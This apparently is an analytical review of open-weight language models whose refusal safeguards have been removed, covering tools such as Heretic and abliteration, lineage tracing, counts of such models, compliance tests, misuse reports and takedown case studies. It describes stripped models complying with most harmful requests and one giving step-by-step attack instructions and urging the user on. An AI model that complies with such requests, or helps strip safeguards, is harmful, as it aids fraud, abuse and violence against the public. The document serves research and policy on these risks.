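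Hugging Face's records don't include offline copies or downloads from other sites, such as Ollama's model library and ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face. A Hugging Face download count can therefore be too low as a measure of use, even when it is too high as a measure of interest. Comparing two similar models over the same period is safer than relying on totals, because many of the errors will affect both models alike.

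### Tracing a model's parent from its weights

Researchers can partly make up for missing labels by comparing the models' weights. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay very close to its parent's, while models that different companies trained from scratch don't have this similarity.

Closeness alone is not enough to draw a family tree, because it does not show which model came first, and two siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* therefore adds several rules. The method assumes that the earlier upload is the parent, which was true of 99.73% of documented pairs, and that compressed copies have no children. It also distinguishes a fan of siblings, produced by training several versions of one model with different settings, from a similar-looking chain of snapshots saved during a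 single training run. In a chain, the models with the most similar weights also have the closest upload dates.

The researchers tested the method on three families whose true structure they knew. It found the right parent for 79% of the Qwen models, 80% of the Llama models and 85% of the Stable Diffusion models. An earlier method found it for 33%, 19% and 51%. An error rate of about one in five is acceptable for studying how a large population grows, but too high for accusing a particular person of copying.

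Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to identify the parent of an individual model. It reads only 100 to 300 MB of a model of about 15 GB, always from the same positions, and compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models. When the evidence is unclear, it names no parent. They tested it on 15 models whose origins the publishers had documented, 13 of which had a parent among eight candidates. In this very small test, the tool named the right parent for all 13 and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs.

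The tool also works on compressed files. On a scale where 1 means two samples point in exactly the same direction, a heavily compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Redistributors' copies should therefore be easy to match to a base model even when they are unlabelled.

Merged models are harder to trace because they have more than one parent. If a merge is 70% model A and 30% model B, and a particular weight is 0.50 in A and 0.40 in B, it will be about 0.47 in the merge. With enough such weights, one should be able to calculate the proportions. But A and B usually come from the same base model and are almost identical, so many different proportions fit nearly as well. Bin Adil and Aamir avoid this problem by requiring the proportions to add up to one, which has the same effect as subtracting the shared base from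 every model. That leaves only what each fine-tune changed, and separate training runs tend to change different things. For one merge with a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

Some kinds of descent leave no trace in the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, so the new model can inherit behaviour without copying any weights. People can also disguise a model's weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that their tool would catch every attempt.

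Comparing weights can show that an unlabelled model descends from Llama or Qwen, but it may not show whether the model's safeguards have been removed. A model fine-tuned to write poetry may be as close to the parent as one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. To find out whether a model still refuses such requests, someone has to run it and test it with them.

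## Direct counts of stripped models, their makers and their users

Researchers who count stripped models run only a small sample of the models on Hugging Face, because testing every one to see whether it still refuses harmful requests would take too long. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that installing one model takes at least ten minutes, and the site already had over 700,000 language models in June 2024. At ten minutes each, installing them one after another would take about 13 years.

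### What 10a Labs counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected every repository from 15 producers it already knew to be prolific. It then used GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model, to sort the resulting 17,727 candidates into five groups.

| Group | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
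| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

Nearly a third of the candidates were false positives, so search terms alone are a poor way to count stripped models.

The originals came from at least 1,055 producers. About 61% of these producers published only once, and together they made less than a fifth of the originals. Just 22 producers made 31%, an average of about 49 each. One leading producer, MuXodious, used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days.

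Redistributors are mostly different people. Only 24% of producers also republish compressed copies, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Of at least 1,011 redistributors, three made 52% of the copies:

- mradermacher, which describes itself as a team, made 2,905. Anyone can ask it to convert a model, and its request system has about 3,000 discussions.
- Triangle104, whose account has since disappeared from the site, made 936. It picked out models whose names or descriptions contained words like "uncensored".
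- RichardErkhov made 364, a small part of an output of more than 26,000 models of all kinds.

10a Labs also estimated what share of each redistributor's output was stripped models. It gives 6% for RichardErkhov, but 364 stripped models out of more than 26,000 is at most 1.4%. Its 80% estimate for mradermacher may be too high for the same reason, so it is unclear whether mradermacher specialises in stripped models or converts whatever people request.

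Producers mostly start from whichever base models are popular. Chinese models made up 1% of new stripped repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these Chinese models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Producers also favour small models, and 41% of the repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which will run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card.

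### The average of 2.4 copies

The 3,471 originals have 8,164 copies, an average of 2.4 each. 10a Labs argues that deleting a producer's page therefore does little to reduce availability, because other people have already republished the model. But the average doesn't show how many originals have any copies. If ten originals had two or three copies each, for an average of 2.4, all ten would remain available after their producers' pages were deleted. The average would be the same if one original had 24 copies and the other nine had none, but then only one would remain available.

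The copies are unevenly distributed across the originals. Redistributors made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals by one producer, huihui-ai, an average of 9.4 each. They made about 6,364 copies of the other 3,279 originals, an average of 1.9 each. Huihui-ai made under 6% of the originals, but 22% of the copies are of its models.

The other producers probably show the same unevenness. The number of originals with no copies would indicate persistence much better than the average does, but 10a Labs did not publish it. Some models may also have several copies that all belong to one redistributor, and all of these would disappear if that account did.

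### The surge after Heretic

Producers used Heretic for none of the originals they published in October 2025. In November they used it to make 132, or 55.5% of that month's total, and in the first quarter of 2026 they used it for 54% of new originals.

Heretic probably caused much of the rise from about 89 originals a month to about 338, but not all of it. If Heretic accounts for 54% of the 338, other methods account for about 155 a month, which is 74% more than the earlier monthly total. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of all originals have no information about the method and another 17% don't name the tool. The earlier figure is also an average over 22 months, so it could hide growth that began before Heretic appeared.

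Heretic also seems to have made producers more likely to keep making models. Of its users, 48.7% stopped at one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning. Heretic's users had published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on examples without refusals. The real difference is probably larger, because Heretic's users had been at work for about four months at most, while some of the fine-tuners had been at work for over two years.

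10a Labs credits Ollama with the earlier growth in applications, partly because 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mention downloading from Hugging Face. Of the 1,643 applications, 499 (30%) use the Dolphin models, which Ollama offers by default. The evidence that Ollama caused the growth is mostly timing, though, and better base models could have had the same effect.

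### Who gets the downloads, and whether the models comply

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories of stripped models from 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million, so stripped models were a small share of the site's downloads.

A few accounts supplied most of these downloads. Mradermacher alone accounted for 21.5%, the top five for 60.6% and the top 20 for 85.8%. According to the abstract, the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60%, but this must be a mistake for the top five, because 5% of the 1,303 providers is 65 accounts and the top 20 alone had far more than 60%. Longpre and colleagues' figures for redistributors show that such concentration is not unique to stripped models.

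Sokhansanj also concludes that compressed copies are mostly unused, because they made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The study counts 2.76 million downloads for GGUF, the main compressed format, but mradermacher, which 10a Labs lists as a maker of compressed copies, had 9.2 million. Sokhansanj classified any model without a compression label as full precision, so that group probably includes many compressed copies. Their true share of downloads is likely well above 10.1%.

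Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, using GPT-5 to classify the answers. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. 10a Labs cites the preprint's figure of 74.1% for the modified models. Larger modified models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

The difference is large enough to hold despite some weaknesses in the test. Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models when choosing the 20, so 80.0% is not an average for all 8,608. Only a few of the 20 had their exact parent among the unmodified models, so most of the comparison is not like for like. One of the five unmodified models, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. The "unsafe" requests ranged from instructions for making methamphetamine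 to a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, which would break Chinese rules.

### Finding stripped models by their relatives

A keyword search misses any stripped model whose maker does not advertise it as one. Lin and colleagues looked for such models through their links to other models and datasets. The page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, for example, said nothing about safeguards but named a training dataset known to contain harmful material. They mapped a network of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, with links showing which had been used to make which. They labelled 2,436 of the models by hand, half with safeguards and half without, and trained a program to predict the labels from each model's description and its neighbours in the network.

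The program was right on 98.9% of the labelled models, compared with 74% for keyword matching. It classified 11,598 of the 17,104 as uncensored. The researchers ran a sample and found that the uncensored models answered 69% of harmful requests without using a known refusal phrase, against 23% for models with safeguards. Compressed copies did so about as often as the models they came from (68% and 72%), which confirms that redistributors pass on the lack of refusals.

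Many of the 11,598 models were never stripped of safeguards, because Lin and colleagues counted any model without effective safeguards, including those that never had any. Seven of the ten most downloaded were unmodified releases from the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million downloads. These seven accounted for about 40% of downloads in the study, so its download figures greatly overstate the demand for stripped models.

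The researchers also found 3,826 of the models (33%) on at least one of five smaller sites, including 2,473 on OpenCSG and 1,670 on ModelScope. Many uncensored models seem to be available on ModelScope, although Sokhansanj had played down the site on the grounds that the Chinese government regulates access to them there.

### Why the totals differ

NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, put the number of abliterated models at more than 5,000 in September 2026. Other counts range from 3,471 to over 12,000.

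| Source | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without effective safeguards, including copies and some ordinary releases | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models that matched keywords, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories published since January 2024, including copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
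| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals only | 3,471 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 5,000 |

Compressed copies affect the totals most. They made up about three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found and two thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs counted. Without them, the first total falls to about 2,950 models and the second to about 4,020 originals and merges. That increase is plausible for eight months that included the Heretic surge.

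The counts also depend on the search terms. Sokhansanj's included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", which would pick up many models that still refuse harmful requests. Lin and colleagues searched for "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "lewd". A search for "abliterated" is much narrower and misses models whose makers removed the safeguards by fine-tuning.

NCITE's figure is lower than WYSU's from four months earlier, but the number may not have fallen. "More than 5,000" could also describe 6,000, and a news release may repeat an older count. WYSU reports about 600 abliterated models in 2024, so the number had grown roughly tenfold by May 2026.

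NCITE's statement that no abliterated model existed in 2023 likewise covers only one method of removing safeguards. *What does abliteration actually cost* recounts that Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models, released Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored that year. He had fine-tuned it on data without refusals. Measuring growth from zero in 2023 therefore makes stripped models seem newer than they are.

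More recent download figures suggest that demand has risen sharply since Sokhansanj's study. Dreamfast reports in *reaper-abliteration analysis* that a producer called HauhauCS had more than 5 million monthly downloads across 22 models in April 2026. At that rate, HauhauCS would match the 43.1 million downloads of Sokhansanj's whole sample in under nine months. Dreamfast is a critic who accuses HauhauCS of copying Heretic's code, but the figure comes from Hugging Face's own counter. That counter can record one person several times, so there may be far fewer users than downloads.

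### Why people make and use them

People who defend stripped models in public usually complain that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, says that refusal training can "impede legitimate research applications" such as adversarial testing, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It* (2025) similarly complains that "censorship and guardrails" limit what models can do for security teams. Someone testing a company's defences may need to ask for a convincing phishing email, a request that looks just like a criminal's.

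WYSU gives examples from law enforcement. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says models without safeguards can help catch criminals, and NCITE's Samuel Hunter says police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

Other makers object to companies deciding what people may ask. Weidmann told NPR that large AI companies' control creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He compares AI to a search engine and calls criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He also fears that limiting unrestricted models to powerful people "will lock in power structures forever". His argument is closer to a political one about who should control AI than to a complaint about a missing feature.

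Some makers also have a commercial motive. Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that a start-up called Abliteration released a stripped version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, within about a month of the original. The stripped version is aimed at developers who find mainstream models too cautious. The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security testing, content moderation, research and defence contracting as uses.

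Although the company sells the absence of refusals, it still blocks text about self-harm and the sexual abuse of children. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US firms were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

Spokespeople and salespeople have reason to emphasise respectable uses. Makers may be more candid in the labels they put on their models. Lin and colleagues grouped these labels into ten purposes, and a model could have more than one.

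| Purpose stated by the maker | Models | Share of 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 43.6% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 29.7% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 20.8% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20.4% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7.2% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7.0% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 3.6% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3.4% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2.1% |
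| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2.0% |

Sex and fiction are much more common here than research or hacking. Searching for "NSFW" and "lewd" must have inflated their share, and a popular model with many compressed copies is counted many times. But role-play has more than eight times as many models as offensive cybersecurity, and the choice of search terms probably doesn't explain a difference that large.

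Lin and colleagues call all ten categories "malicious functionalities", which is too broad because it would include a novelist writing a sex scene and a doctor asking about anatomy. The categories also take little account of consent or age, which separate most erotic fiction from abuse.

### Evidence of misuse

Commercial websites provide some of the clearest evidence of use. Lin and colleagues identified 52 sites that ran on uncensored models, relying mainly on network traffic, settings pages and online discussions. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play, eight offered adult storytelling, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. At least 25 used a model not licensed for commercial use.

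One of the role-play sites, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged members $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It ran two Dolphin models under other names. Journalists had reported that users were creating prompts about child sexual abuse, and when the site began to remove these prompts, some users found ways around its rules. Download counts would barely reflect this serious misuse, because the site needs only a few copies of a model to serve thousands of people.

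The websites suggest that hosted use is not as rare as Sokhansanj thought. Sokhansanj had found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many hosted models. Venice.ai also sells access to an uncensored model at $0.20 per million input tokens, and 10a Labs found 77 GitHub repositories that used either Venice.ai's service or the Dolphin model that Venice.ai had commissioned.

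Criminal forums provide less evidence. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications such as WormGPT, whose seller said it ran on GPT-J-6B. EleutherAI released that model before refusal training became common, so WormGPT's seller had no refusals to remove. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a substitute for such services, and one shared a script for running several stripped models locally.

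The other reports are mostly individual claims. WYSU describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who said they had used an "uncensored" AI to work out how much explosive would destroy Trump Tower. It also describes a cybercrime forum user who wanted to make scam calls with AI and got a recommendation for Heretic. Neither account shows that the person used a stripped model successfully or got correct information from it.

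NCITE has demonstrated such models to members of Congress and their staff. At a demonstration in September 2026, a staff member asked one how to carry out a terrorist attack and received step-by-step instructions. The staff member then typed "Should I do this?", and the model answered yes. Hunter worries about this encouragement, particularly for isolated people. The demonstration is good evidence of how the model responds, but not of how often people ask such questions in earnest.

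### Whether a quarter of the applications are malicious

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 GitHub applications (25%) as explicitly malicious. The malicious ones include two hacking and malware tools by one developer, with 201 and 25 stars. It classified the other 1,232 as "ambiguous", meaning that people could use them for either good or harmful purposes. It classified none as harmless, although 16% of the applications simply process documents.

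10a Labs argues that the lack of safeguards is a deliberate choice in all of these applications. But it also says that Dolphin is so common mainly because Ollama makes it easy to install. If so, some developers may have chosen Dolphin for convenience, with little concern for whether it refuses requests.

Another problem is that the definition of "malicious" covers not only hacking, fraud and malware but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". A classifier that applied this last criterion loosely could label almost any application built on a stripped model as malicious.

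As with the counts of models, the classifier made a single pass and nobody checked its decisions. Modest errors could greatly change the reported share of malicious applications. Suppose that 164 of the 1,643 applications (10%) were really malicious, and that the classifier flagged 148 of them but also flagged 18% of the other 1,479. The reported total would be about 414, or 25%, even though 83% of the classifier's decisions were right.

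10a Labs' classifier may have performed better than this. Sokhansanj tested several language models on another task, sorting 300 answers into six categories. Given the same instructions, GPT-5 agreed with a human's judgement 99.3% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 57.3%. Because accuracy can vary this much, only a check against human judgements will show how well a particular classifier performs.

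Lin and colleagues had two security professionals spend seven days reviewing 1,045 GitHub repositories. The reviewers found 229 applications that used uncensored models and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious: 11 for adult role-play and three for adult storytelling. They found none designed for hacking and described most of the rest as having benign purposes.

The two percentages are not directly comparable. Lin and colleagues finished collecting data before most of the growth in applications, and they searched for model names, while 10a Labs also searched for application types. Their sample includes applications that use ordinary models without refusal training, which probably lowers the malicious share. One of their 14 cases, HitlerGPT, runs on such a model.

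The human review is more trustworthy for the applications it covered, but it is older and smaller. The true share for 2026 could well be above 6%, and 25% is at best a rough estimate. Both figures are shares of repositories, not of use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each.

### The marginal-risk argument

Even a perfect count of stripped models would not show their marginal risk, which is the harm that would not have happened without them. *Guardrails Under Test* describes the usual objection to claims of added harm, which is that anyone determined enough could already have found the information with a search engine.

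Suppose 100 people ask a stripped model for help with a scam. Seventy of them could have found the same help through a search, and 20 could have talked an ordinary chatbot into providing it. Only the other ten needed the stripped model, though it may have saved the rest some time. A count of downloads or applications would be the same if all 100 had needed it.

*Guardrails Under Test* tries to measure how much AI models add to what a person could find online. Researchers at Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, gave 27 models a range of requests about terrorism. They compared the answers with the results of an AI agent's web search, which was meant to match what a competent person could find in a comparable time. On weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was available online. Nine gave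 technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

This is a fair answer to the claim that AI adds nothing to a search engine. It is less helpful on stripped models, because only two of the 27 models had been deliberately stripped of their safeguards. At least 13 of the 15 models that beat the web search, and at least seven of the nine that gave usable instructions, were therefore ordinary ones.

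The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, so removing refusals clearly affects compliance. But when the stated purpose of a request changed from causing harm to doing research, compliance across the 27 models rose from 17% to 42%. Someone willing to lie can get much of what they want from a model with its refusals intact, so removing them adds less risk than it otherwise would.

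The article has other replies that do not depend on new information. A model can answer follow-up questions, correct mistakes and encourage someone who is hesitating, and these small effects may add up over a long conversation. A person who runs a stripped model at home also needs no account and leaves no record with a provider, which could otherwise notice a pattern of requests and block them. Neither a search engine nor a closed chatbot offers both this kind of help and this freedom from monitoring.

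Sceptics quoted in the article argue that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible and simple, and that AI has so far made them more efficient without transforming what they do. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this but points out that a stripped model is all three. That makes adoption plausible but isn't evidence that terrorists have adopted stripped models. The article also cites more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to over 70 deaths, in which AI acted as an operational assistant. These cases involve AI tools of all kinds, so they can't show how much stripped models contributed.

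The objection about search engines is weakest when the output is itself the harm. Someone who generates sexual material about children has done more than find information available elsewhere. The objection is stronger for general knowledge, such as how a common type of fraud works.

The same reasoning applies to the benefits. A stripped model helps a security researcher little if an ordinary model will answer once the researcher explains the purpose, but a great deal if the ordinary model keeps refusing. To measure either effect, researchers would have to give people the stripped and intact versions of the same model and let them keep trying, as real users do. The compliance rates from Sokhansanj, Lin and colleagues, and Tech Against Terrorism all come from requests made only once.

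## Case reports: forks that remove a restriction, and what happens after a takedown

Most developers who fork a program want to add something to it, and little of the research on forks applies to people who remove safeguards from a model. The closest parallels in software are projects that remove functions a vendor built in for its own benefit, such as tracking.

### Stripping out the vendor's functions

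Microsoft publishes the source code of its editor, Visual Studio Code, under the permissive MIT licence. To make the version most people install, Microsoft adds its own customisations, including telemetry that reports on how people use the program, and releases the result under a more restrictive licence (Visual Studio Magazine, 2019). VSCodium is the editor without those additions. Its maintainers wrote scripts that download Microsoft's code, build it and publish the finished program, and GitHub's automated build service runs them.

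The maintainers say that VSCodium is not a fork, and under Robles and González-Barahona's definitions it is closer to a derivation, because it stays compatible with the original. According to Best of JS's *VSCodium*, a page of statistics from August 2025, the project was seven years old and still active, with 121 contributors and a code change within the past week. They had made about 1,590 commits, or roughly 19 a month, which is very few for a project that releases a full code editor.

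ungoogled-chromium is harder to maintain because the functions its developers object to are in the source code itself. They start from Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome. The developers of ungoogled-chromium remove code that depends on Google's web services, using settings, scripts and patches (files that list changes to make to the code). LinuxLinks' *ungoogled-chromium* notes that one of the disabled functions is Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites. Users therefore lose a protection along with the tracking.

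Keeping the changes as patches makes each update easier. If a project has 100 patches and a new version of the browser changes the code that three of them apply to, the maintainers repair those three and take the rest of the new version as it is. If they had rewritten large parts of the browser, they would have to reconcile far more of the new code with their own.

Some work remains, though. In an old README, the developer of ungoogled-chromium warned that some privacy-invading code would slip through because Chromium is so large and keeps changing. Volunteers also supply many of the finished programs, and nobody can guarantee that these programs are authentic, according to *Bringing back the "Don't" in "Don't be evil"*, a copy of the project's README.

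Both projects would have no new versions to strip if the vendor stopped publishing its source code. A vendor can also make the stripped version less useful while still publishing the code. Microsoft's terms reserve its marketplace for add-ons to its own products, so VSCodium's users get add-ons from a separate marketplace. VSCodium also depends on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, to build and distribute its program.

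Heretic does much the same job for stripped models as these scripts do for VSCodium. A producer can run it on one base model after another, but only while developers keep releasing weights.

### Two software takedowns

Legal trouble was the main reason for about a tenth of the forks in the Wikipedia catalogue. Rights holders tried to get the programs youtube-dl and Yuzu removed, arguing that they helped people get around copy protection.

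youtube-dl downloads videos from YouTube and similar sites. On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, sent GitHub a takedown notice, and GitHub removed the project along with 17 related repositories. According to The Next Web's *GitHub restores popular YouTube downloader three weeks after its takedown* (2020), the notice also complained about the use of songs by artists such as Taylor Swift and Justin Timberlake.

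Developers protested the youtube-dl takedown by republishing the code. Slashdot's *RIAA's YouTube-DL Takedown Ticks Off Developers and GitHub's CEO* quotes a report that hundreds of new forks and copies appeared within several days, some of them on GitHub itself.

The digital rights group EFF (2020) then wrote to GitHub on the project's behalf, explaining that the code contained no songs, only links to a few in the automated tests, and that the program did not decrypt the protected streams of subscription services. The developers changed the repository, and GitHub restored it on 16 November. In its notice, GitHub (2020) offered to restore forks whose owners made similar changes. GitHub also revised its policy on such claims, as Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl* reported.

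WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses on video, points out in *Archivists' Victory over Overbroad Copyright Claim* that the takedown threatened a key platform for coordinating the developers' work. The code itself was never in danger of disappearing, but hundreds of scattered copies would not have replaced the one place where users reported faults and developers agreed on repairs.

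A year later, the most active version was yt-dlp, begun in January 2021. Its developers built it on youtube-dlc, an earlier fork that had gone inactive, and were releasing new versions more often than the original project. None of the hundreds of protest copies seems to have become a well-known project. They were useful as backups during the three weeks the original was missing, but nobody appears to have checked how many stayed online afterwards.

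Yuzu, an emulator that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer, fared worse. Nintendo sued the company behind it in February 2024, and they settled about a week later. The company agreed to pay $2.4 million, stop work on Yuzu and give up its website. Its developers also ended work on Citra, their emulator for an older Nintendo console.

Other people published forks within days, including one called Suyu. Nintendo pursued the copies too. The code host GitLab removed Suyu in March, and GitHub removed 8,535 repositories containing Yuzu's code after a single notice in late April. Almost all of these were probably social forks that nobody was developing.

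Yuzu's code survived the lawsuit. A little over a year after the settlement, developers were working on newer forks such as Citron and Eden, largely on servers they ran themselves. The first forks to attract attention did not last. The lawsuit removed the original team and forced their successors to start again with new names, new websites and a smaller audience. An emulator needs continuing work to run new games properly, so the delay affected users in a way it would not have with a finished program.

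### Deepfake models and Civitai's new rules

The best-documented crackdown on AI models involves image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, examined models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", almost all designed to produce realistic pictures of a real person. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times.

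The makers of these deepfake models add a person's likeness instead of removing refusals, but the results, like stripped models, are derivatives that many people want removed. They are also easy to make. Most are adapters, and some makers needed only 20 photographs of the person. Of 2,083 deepfake models that the researchers identified by hand, 96% depicted women.

A few people made a large share of these models, as with stripped models. Of the 2,804 people who uploaded a "Celebrity" model, half uploaded only one, while a single user uploaded 975. Tips on the site came to only about $1,500, so they can't have been much of a motive.

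Civitai already banned suggestive pictures of real people, but the rule applied to pictures on the site, not to what a model could produce elsewhere. An uploader could comply by choosing modest sample images. Hugging Face had a stricter rule against content published without the consent of the people it represents, yet Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 200 deepfake models there.

Civitai enforced another of its rules much better. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no model on the site for making photorealistic pictures of minors. They took this as a sign that a host can keep out material it actively looks for.

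In 2025 Civitai tightened its rules twice, and a competitor followed.

| Date | Site | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Civitai | Banned some sexual and self-harm content; stopped people earning money from content depicting real people and made it harder to find |
| 22 May 2025 | Civitai | Announced the removal of all models and images depicting real people |
| July 2025 | Tensor.Art | "Temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models |

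Civitai's May announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), said its ban on depicting real people was a condition for continuing talks with payment companies. The ban covered every picture of a real person, however innocent. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

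Many makers moved their models to Tensor.Art, which introduced its own restrictions within two months. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that the makers were running out of easy places to host their work. Other users had meanwhile organised an archive. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that Hugging Face removed some of the models reported to it but left others.

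The 5,000 models equal about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The true share was probably lower, because people had been uploading almost 2,400 new models a month at the end of 2024. This archive therefore saved only a minority of the banned models, though other archives may have saved more.

### What the archives kept

The broadest measurement comes from Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. They searched eight hubs for image models whose makers advertised uses that the hubs prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947 such models up to May 2026. Most were for sexual content, and more than a third were for copyrighted characters. Only 935 were for likenesses of real people.

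CivArchive, a site that indexes models from other hubs and publishes no content rules, had 8,318 of the models. A large batch arrived on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change. Wang and colleagues suggest that makers were moving to a more tolerant site. But they report that all of CivArchive's models were mirrored from elsewhere, so a single bulk import by the archive's operators or users could have produced the same pattern.

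New uploads of these models to Civitai fell only slightly, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence about the effect of the ban on real people, which came late in May and affected only a small part of what the researchers counted. The April figure may also be too low, because the researchers finished collecting data a year later and their count would have missed any model Civitai had deleted by then.

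CivArchive still provided access to 997 models that Civitai had removed. These were 11.99% of the models on CivArchive and about 4% of all the models in the study, though the abstract of *Monet* gives 11.99% as the share of all the models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, found that 63.0% of the models users shared there through one archive had been deleted from their original site at least once. People have more reason to link to an archive when the original is gone, which may explain much of the difference.

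Both studies began with models that people could still find, so their samples left out any model that had disappeared completely. Neither figure therefore measures the chance that a deleted model survives. *From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends that sites concentrate on preventing publication because deletion comes too late. That may be good advice, but a sample of surviving models can't show how often deletion works.

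The archives also depend on other sites. CivArchive mostly links to files hosted elsewhere, and 31% of its models in the study had no direct link to a file, only links to pages on other hubs. Many of the direct links led to Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded 3,820 archived files. About 80% of the repositories holding these files had a missing or empty description, which makes them hard for moderators to notice. If Hugging Face found and deleted those repositories, many models would lose a copy at once.

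### Triangle104 and the rules at Hugging Face

The closest case involving language models with their safeguards removed is Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor in 10a Labs' survey. Its profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after the researchers finished collecting data in March 2026. 10a Labs says the account's 936 copies persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many of them do. It also doesn't say who removed the account from Hugging Face. The company may have closed it, or its owner may have left.

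The claim that the copies persist is plausible, but the surviving copies are more likely to be other redistributors' conversions of the same originals than copies of Triangle104's own files. Those files were compressed, and people almost never make new models from compressed ones. Without the 936, and if nothing else had changed, the survey would still contain 7,228 copies of 3,471 originals, an average of 2.1 each instead of 2.4. The average can't show how many models lost their only compressed copy, but someone could find out by checking each of the 936 for another version.

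Hugging Face has no obvious rule against removing refusals. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and notes that a model with its refusals removed isn't necessarily designed for any of these. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, the company also bans spam, including "excessive bulk activity", which could conceivably apply to someone uploading hundreds of conversions. Its terms of service let it remove anything at its discretion.

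The company has used these powers sparingly. In early October 2026 it took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose maker, Audnai, had advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found another stripped GLM-5.3 by Audnai still on the site, although users had to accept conditions to download it. Other makers' models with descriptions that mentioned offensive cybersecurity also remained. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated these models differently. If it acts mainly on how makers describe their models, they can avoid removal by writing more neutral descriptions.

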